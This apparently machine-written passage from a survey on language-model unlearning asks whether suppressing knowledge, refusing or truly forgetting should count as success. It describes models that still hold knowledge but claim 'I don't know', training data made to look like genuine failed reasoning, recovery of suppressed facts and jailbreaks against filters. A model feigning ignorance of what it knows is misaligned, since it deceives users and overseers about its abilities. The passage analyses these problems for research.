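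BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout, and the method in the last row scores so far below it that the resulting model can't be behaving like one that never learned the facts. That model may refuse or produce other text that contains no guess. It may also have learned to avoid the true answers specifically, which would mean it retains a trace of them. The leak score can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading the responses could.

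Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems draw each token only from the most likely ones, up to a total probability called top-p. As Reisizadeh and colleagues drew more responses on TOFU, leakage rose quickly with top-p at 1.0 but stayed nearly constant with top-p at 0.2. A test should include the settings of the service that will run the model, and looser ones if users can change them.

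### Asking for the fact indirectly

A model may fail to state a fact when asked directly but still use it to answer another question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man named Louis Joseph, whose French citizenship the model is meant to forget. The indirect question is on which continent he held citizenship, with no mention of France. A correct answer suggests that the model still connects him with France.

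They built questions with six logical structures from two sources, a set of facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and tried six unlearning methods on three models. For each type of question, they measured

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}},$$

which is 1 if the model can no longer answer any of the questions and 0 if unlearning made no difference. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.72 for direct questions and 0.61 for simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph. It dropped to 0.31 for questions that require eliminating alternatives and to 0.27 for questions that reason backwards from something that is false. A test limited to direct questions would have made NPO look much more thorough.

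The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On Qwen3-14B, NPO did better against backward reasoning (0.52) than against direct questions (0.28), so testing one type of indirect question can't replace testing the others.

These scores also lack a comparison with a retrained model, which proved important for repeated sampling. A model without the knowledge might still guess Europe from a person's name, and listing the alternatives in the question makes guessing easier. The scores could also overstate forgetting. One method had the best forgetting score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but halved the model's performance on a general reasoning test, so the model may have failed the indirect questions because it could no longer reason through them.

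Qian and colleagues did not test refusal training, but it seems especially likely to have this weakness. The model learns to refuse particular kinds of question, and a question about continents may not resemble one about nationality.

### Training forgetting and refusal separately

Forget-aware self-distillation (FASD) uses separate training losses for the knowledge and the refusal. Chen and colleagues start with a model that has learned about invented people from photographs and biographies, and keep a frozen copy of it as a reference.

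One loss acts only on the words that carry the forgotten fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. For each of those tokens, let $\rho_t$ be the log of its current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy. The loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \rho_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its slope with respect to $\rho_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta\rho_t)$. The slope is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.4$, as in the experiments, it is down to 0.24 once the token is about 150 times less likely than before. The push therefore fades before it drives the true answer to the bottom of the ranking.

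The refusal comes from a different loss. The model generates its own replies to forget questions, while the frozen copy is also instructed that it has no information about the person. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. The copy still contains the answer and might complete a half-written name, so Chen and colleagues first remove the true answer's tokens from its predictions. A third loss protects the model's answers to retain questions, using a copy that has been given the correct answers.

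On Qwen3-VL-8B, FASD cut ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on forget questions from 61.7% to 5.0%, but much of that fall came from counting refusals as wrong answers. Forced-choice accuracy is the better test, and it fell from 64.2% to 15.8%, below the 25% expected by chance. The model ranked the true answer first, second, third and last in 16%, 30%, 30% and 24% of cases, so picking its lowest-ranked option would have done no better than chance. When Chen and colleagues moved the right option through all four positions, accuracy was 27.7%, so the below-chance result in the original order probably reflected the position of the options. The model refused only 1.2% of retain questions.

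They also removed the losses one at a time:

| | Forced-choice accuracy, forget questions | Refusals, retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 15.8% | 1.2% |
| Without the loss on the forgotten words | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| Without the refusal loss | 58.3% | 0.0% |
| Without the retain loss | 8.3% | 100.0% |

The second row is what we would expect if refusal training alone conceals knowledge. The third is more surprising because the loss meant to remove the knowledge hardly did so by itself, given that the original model scored 64.2%. The two losses worked only in combination, so FASD separates forgetting from refusal less cleanly than its design suggests. Refusals could also account for some of the drop to 15.8% by interfering with the choice of letter, as they apparently did for the instructed model.

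The clearest sign of remaining knowledge is that Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0% on a separate test set about the same people, with reworded questions and altered photographs. Rewording is unlikely to be the main reason accuracy remained this high, because it stayed at 3.9% when Chen and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the original photographs. The model may have learned to refuse, or to forget, when it sees particular images. On the separate test set, accuracy fell further for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, from 49.2% to 7.5%, but only from 41.7% to 35.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

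### When hidden knowledge matters

Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge leaves it in the weights, where someone may find a way to restore it. Qian and colleagues tried to recover facts that models had apparently forgotten, without telling the models anything new. Some of their techniques changed only the prompt or the way of drawing responses, and another altered the model itself. The share of direct questions that became answerable again ranged from none to more than nine in ten, depending on the method, the model and the technique. Facts behind multi-step questions were often easier to recover than facts behind direct ones. No unlearning method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and undamaged reasoning. (Lucky guesses presumably account for some of the recoveries, since there was again no retrained model for comparison.)

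People who build filters can cite such results to defend their approach. Pan and Wang call leaving the knowledge in the weights a deliberate trade-off. They argue that methods that change the weights damage other abilities and often only suppress the knowledge anyway. ICCU leaves the model's abilities intact, and its operator can read and withdraw its rules.

The factual part of this reply is well supported. IDK+AP changed the weights, and multiple-choice accuracy on the forget questions fell by 0.4 points. But some methods that change the weights remove much more knowledge than ICCU does. RMU followed by ReVa removed most of Zephyr-7B's measurable knowledge of the biology questions, while ICCU removes none. Without the filter, Qwen3-14B still gets 79.6% of those questions right.

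Whether that difference matters depends on who has access to the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send questions, they can't remove the filter, so what they can learn depends on which questions get past it. The reply holds in this case, and a refusal rate measured on realistic questions is close to what the company needs to know. The questions should include indirect ones, since a filter that recognises topics could miss a question that never mentions its topic. The company also has to keep the weights secure, and it would need further safeguards if it let customers fine-tune the model.

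The reply fails when a developer releases the weights for anyone to download. A user can then simply run the model without the filter and get the original model's 79.6%. A determined user could also undo some methods that change the weights, but these methods are still better than a filter because undoing them takes work. Refusal training is only slightly better than a filter here if a multiple-choice question is enough to get past it. Before a release, developers need evidence about whether the knowledge is gone, including what happens when someone alters the model.

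The reply also fails if the aim is to stop holding someone's personal data. A filter can keep a hosted model from repeating a home address, but the company still has a model that contains the address.

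## Is refusal the behaviour unlearning should produce?

A model that refuses every question in its forget set has a coverage of 100%, but researchers disagree about whether that is a good result because they have different goals for unlearning. Some want an unlearned model to behave as if it had never seen the data. Others want it to be honest about what it no longer knows, or to give the person asking a useful reply.

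### Matching a model that never saw the data

The classical aim of unlearning is a model that nobody can tell apart from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues test for this on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, with a score called forget quality. They compare the unlearned model with one fine-tuned on only the fictitious authors to be kept.

The test measures how strongly each model prefers the truth. For each forget question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and five false answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in similar wording, such as one that gives Carmen Montenegro's genre as romance. The truth ratio is

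$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponents correct for differences in length. The ratio is near 0 if the model strongly prefers the truth and near 1 if it has no preference. The true answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning makes the exact wording it taught unusually likely.

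Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every forget question in both models, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ are the shares of questions with a ratio of at most $r$ in the unlearned and retrained models, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_r |F_u(r) - F_r(r)|.$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the models. A model that makes the true answer much less likely than the false ones will also fail, because nothing in the retrained model's training would steer it away from the true answer.

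Before unlearning, the p-value on the 400 questions at the 10% level was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including refusal training, reached 0.05 at the 1% level. P-values from different levels are not comparable. The gap that gives $2 \times 10^{-19}$ with 400 questions would give only about 0.03 with the 40 questions at the 1% level, so a high forget quality there is weaker evidence of a match than at the 10% level.

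Refusals barely affect forget quality. As in other comparisons of true and false answers, a habit of refusing cancels out of the truth ratio, at least when the answers are equally long. A model that had kept its knowledge would therefore fail however often it refused, while one that had forgotten could pass whether it refused, guessed or invented an answer.

The aim behind the test is stricter, since it covers what the model writes as well as what it prefers. Liu and colleagues use this aim to argue against refusals. They note that once a classifier has recognised a forget question, a stock refusal would stop the leak. But a model that had never seen the data would be very unlikely to give one, so a system that always does so fails to meet the aim.

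Their own method, ECO, distorts the flagged question and lets the model answer it. ECO changes one number in each token's vector and adjusts the strength of the change until the model's scores are close to an estimate of the retrained model's. For multiple-choice questions, the target can be random guessing. In TOFU tests with two models and all three forget levels, one version of ECO achieved a forget quality close to 1 each time, with no loss on other questions.

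However, ECO doesn't change the model's weights, so they still contain the original answers. High forget quality therefore shows only that a system responds as if it had forgotten, not that anything has been removed. Maini and colleagues leave prompt-based unlearning out of TOFU, arguing that it gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten, and the same objection applies to ECO.

Liu and colleagues are probably right about stock refusals on TOFU. TOFU's retrained model has been fine-tuned on thousands of full answers about invented authors, which would encourage it to invent answers about unfamiliar ones. When Shen and colleagues asked a retrained model about a contract it had never seen, it made up a date. Other models might readily say that they have no information about an obscure person. Researchers could settle the question by measuring the retrained model's own refusal rate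 on the forget set. If it refuses 5% of those questions, the target is 5%, and a coverage of 100% is 95 percentage points too high.

### Admitting ignorance

Copying the retrained model also means copying its inventions, and Gu and colleagues consider those a failure. They define honest unlearning separately for the two sets. On retain questions, the model should keep both its abilities and its honesty. On forget questions, it should have lost the targeted knowledge, say so, and keep saying so when a user rephrases the question or gently asks again. They count three kinds of response to a forget question as dishonest:

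- confidently giving the forgotten answer
- making up an explanation or a substitute fact
- admitting ignorance once and then abandoning that position when asked again

They object to substitutes because a false answer misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance does. They asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A model treated with RMU made up a description of the drug, while one treated with NPO produced repeated tokens. Only a reader who already knew about Vioxx would recognise the first reply as false, but anyone could see that the second was useless.

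The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) makes a model as uncertain as possible about forgotten material, and the model sometimes responds with gibberish. *BLADE* argues that this can be better than a plausible falsehood, and that a later processing step could replace the gibberish with "I don't know".

A substitute can also be vague without being false. After unlearning with *ReLearn* (2025), a model asked to complete a sentence about where Sven Eriksson lives gave "a notable location within a major European city" instead of his street address in Stockholm. The reply leaves out the address but still narrows down where he lives. It also reads like an answer and gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

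The first item on Gu and colleagues' list is hard to defend as dishonesty. A model that gives the answer it was meant to forget has failed to forget it, but the response is true. A response of "I don't know" would be false if the model still had the answer. Gu and colleagues also recognise this problem, which they call masked knowledge.

"I don't know" is an honest reply only if the model no longer has the knowledge. ICCU gives this reply to forget questions, although the model behind the filter still answers most of WMDP's biology questions correctly. "I can't answer questions about this topic" would be accurate for ICCU. For a model that has really forgotten, "I don't know" is accurate, and "I will not answer" would wrongly suggest that it has an answer to withhold. A model that can pick the right answer from four options can't be defended on the grounds that its knowledge is as good as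 gone. That defence might apply if no ordinary question could bring the knowledge out, much as a person may truthfully say they don't know a name they can't recall.

Some training data makes the problem worse by imitating ignorance in detail. *R-TOFU* used GPT-4o to write examples of hesitant reasoning that end without an answer, instructing it to make each one "look as if a language model is genuinely trying to reason". A model can learn to produce such text while still retaining the answer. Its written reasoning would then falsely suggest that the answer had been removed, and would do so more convincingly than a short refusal.

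Under the honesty standard, 100% coverage is a good result only if other tests show that the knowledge is gone and the model still refuses when the user asks again. The wording of a refusal also matters, but most refusal detectors count "I don't know" and "I won't answer" alike. Researchers could choose the wording after testing the model, and have it say "I don't know" only where forced-choice accuracy has fallen to chance.

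Honest unlearning requires that a model not invent answers about what it was meant to forget. Retraining without the forgotten data doesn't ensure this, because a retrained model can still invent answers even though it lacks the knowledge.

### Giving the user a useful reply

Even an honest refusal may be of little use to the person who asked. To try to measure this, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate replies from RULE and rival methods for readability (fluency, grammar and clarity), helpfulness (how well the reply addresses the user's intent without revealing the forgotten information) and truthfulness (factual accuracy). The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, out of 100.

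| | Readability | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 26.4 | 91.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 33.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO with a loss that protects retain answers | 92.1 | 56.6 | 69.6 |
| Refusal training, RULE's first stage | 90.7 | 34.8 | 94.8 |
| RULE with GRPO | 99.6 | 71.9 | 95.7 |

The original model has the lowest helpfulness score in the table because it gives people the answers they asked for. This makes sense as a penalty for leaks, but it is not what a user would mean by "helpfulness". The truthfulness score is limited because a judge that sees only the reply can check its claims about the world, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge it says it lacks. A model that merely masks its knowledge can therefore get a high truthfulness score.

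RULE rewards the model for naming the person in a refusal. This could help users by showing them that the system interpreted the question correctly and that rephrasing it is unlikely to work. Helpfulness rose from 34.8 to 71.9 between the two stages, but at least part of the rise came from the model leaking much less, which raises helpfulness by definition. Zhang and colleagues' tests of RULE's components don't include a version without the naming reward, so its contribution is unclear.

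Two models with 100% coverage can differ a lot in usefulness. One could give the same curt sentence every time, while the other could name what it can't discuss and offer help with something related. Ratings like Zhang and colleagues' can show this difference, preferably with separate scores for leakage and refusal quality.

### When a refusal reveals what was removed

Naming the subject in a refusal can do harm if the subject is private. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that distinctive refusals can reveal which people and questions a model was trained to forget.

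An unusual refusal can be harmful even if the model never gives the forgotten answer. Au and colleagues describe a clinical assistant made to forget a patient's HIV treatment, and a legal assistant that refuses to discuss one company's confidential plan to buy another. In both cases, the refusal could confirm the connection that the unlearning was meant to hide.

Replies other than refusals can also reveal that a model has undergone unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) compared Yi-34B with a version treated with RMU. The treated model's replies to WMDP questions were often incoherent, while both versions stayed coherent on MMLU questions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that unnatural replies can show that unlearning took place. The privacy objection therefore applies to any behaviour that a model shows only on forgotten material.

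How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses similar questions that have nothing to do with a deletion request. Let $C$ be the coverage and $U$ the refusal rate on comparable questions about people the model never knew. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that someone was deliberately forgotten by

$$\frac{C}{U}.$$

If the model refuses every question about forgotten people and 2% of questions about unknown people, a refusal makes the odds that the person was forgotten 50 times higher. If it instead refuses 80% of questions about unknown people, a refusal raises those odds by only a quarter.

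It would be better for a model to admit ignorance about unknown people, in the same words it uses for forgotten ones, than to invent answers about both. Either approach would make forgotten people hard to tell apart from unknown ones, but inventing answers would spread falsehoods about real people who had asked to be forgotten. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ already takes its refusal from the original model's replies about things that don't exist.

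Refusal rates on the forget and retain sets can't show whether this works, because the model has learned the material in both. A privacy study would need a third set of questions about people who never appeared in training. The model should refuse most of these questions, so a high refusal rate on this set would not be over-refusal, but it should not refuse questions about people it knows.

### Erasing the knowledge and refusing as well

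In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to combine real forgetting with clear refusals. They argue that models often produce gibberish or invented answers after their knowledge is erased, while methods that only teach refusal leave the knowledge intact. Their method, energy-based unlearning alignment (EUA), trains the model to lose the knowledge, then uses the trace left by that training to determine when the model should refuse.

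EUA relies on a quantity called free energy. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$. The free energy is

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v / T},$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. The energy is low when at least one token has a high score, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has an answer. It is high when no token scores well.

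Training penalises forget answers whose energy is below one limit and retain answers whose energy is above another. Both limits are calculated from the original model, using only the lower-scoring half of the vocabulary for forget answers and the higher-scoring half for retain answers. An ordinary loss on the retain answers helps to preserve them.

The model first writes a reply to the question. EUA then averages the energy of the reply's few highest-energy tokens, and replaces the reply with a stock refusal if the average is above a threshold midway between the two limits. EUA is therefore partly a filter, but it checks the reply for signs of forgetting rather than the question for a forbidden topic.

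High energy doesn't by itself prove that the model has lost the knowledge. If a model lowered the scores of all tokens by the same amount, the energy would rise by that amount, but every probability would stay the same. So in principle, training could satisfy the energy limit on a forget question without making the true answer any less likely.

The results suggest that EUA does more than change every answer letter's score equally. On WMDP, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.6% to 25.7% in biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% in cybersecurity. An equal change would have left the same letter with the highest score on each question, so accuracy would have stayed the same.

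The next table shows scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B at TOFU's 10% level. Erasing quality combines four measures of how well the model can still produce the forgotten answers. Retention quality is a similar score for what the model should keep. Language quality is a language model's rating of replies to forget questions.

| | Erasing quality | Retention quality | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
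| Original model | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| RMU | 6.95 | 6.71 | 0.26 |
| EUA | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

RMU's language score of 0.26 shows how erasure without refusal can look to a user. EUA flagged all 400 forget questions, with and without a jailbreak prompt. The filter from Thaker and colleagues flagged 96.8% without one and 95.6% with one. But EUA had trained on these questions, so the 100% may not hold for new ones. The main results don't include a refusal rate for retain questions. EUA's high retention score suggests that it did little harm there, but the score doesn't measure over-refusal.

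The loss of general ability was larger on WMDP, where MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. Yang and colleagues report a larger drop for RMU, to 49.4%, but Liu and colleagues found that RMU left the same model with 57.5% on MMLU and 29.7% in biology. Compared with that version of RMU, EUA lowers biology accuracy by another four points but also lowers MMLU accuracy by about five more.

EUA comes closer to the honesty standard than refusal training alone, because there is evidence that its refusals reflect lost knowledge. Someone with the weights could switch off the refusals, but that alone would not restore the original model's answers. EUA still doesn't meet the retrained-model standard, since a model that had never seen the data would be unlikely to refuse every question. And if an EUA model refused all questions about forgotten people but few about unknown ones, its refusals would reveal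 a great deal about who had been forgotten.

### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

No single standard suits every reason for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and warns that conflating them creates confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

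For a privacy request, the retrained model is the right standard for what remains in the weights, because the person wants the data gone. If the retrained model would make up facts about the person, though, it is a poor standard for replies. The unlearned model should reply that it has no information, as it would for anyone absent from its training data, and the refusal should not be distinctive enough to reveal the request. Coverage of 100% is therefore desirable only if the model also refuses most questions about people who were never in its training data.

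Copyright claims are closer to the retrained-model standard in both respects. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the first Harry Potter book, then measured how closely the unlearned model's text resembled the original passages, using a model without this fine-tuning as the baseline. This comparison suits a copyright complaint, which concerns copied text. A model never trained on the book could still learn who Harry Potter is from reviews and encyclopedias, so refusing every question about him would remove far more than the claim requires. The model should answer other questions but decline to reproduce long passages. It can also explain why it declines, since the ownership of a famous book is usually public.

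When the knowledge is hazardous, the retrained model may not be safe enough, because a capable model could work out a dangerous method from harmless material even if its training data never included the method. Developers therefore have reason to want refusals that a retrained model would not give. These refusals reveal little, because people already know that developers want to keep models from helping with biological weapons. An explicit "I can't help with this" is also better than an invented answer, which could mislead a student or a doctor with a legitimate question. Coverage of 100% is a sensible goal here, provided that the model still answers harmless questions in the same field. If the developer plans to release the weights, unlearning must also remove the knowledge itself.
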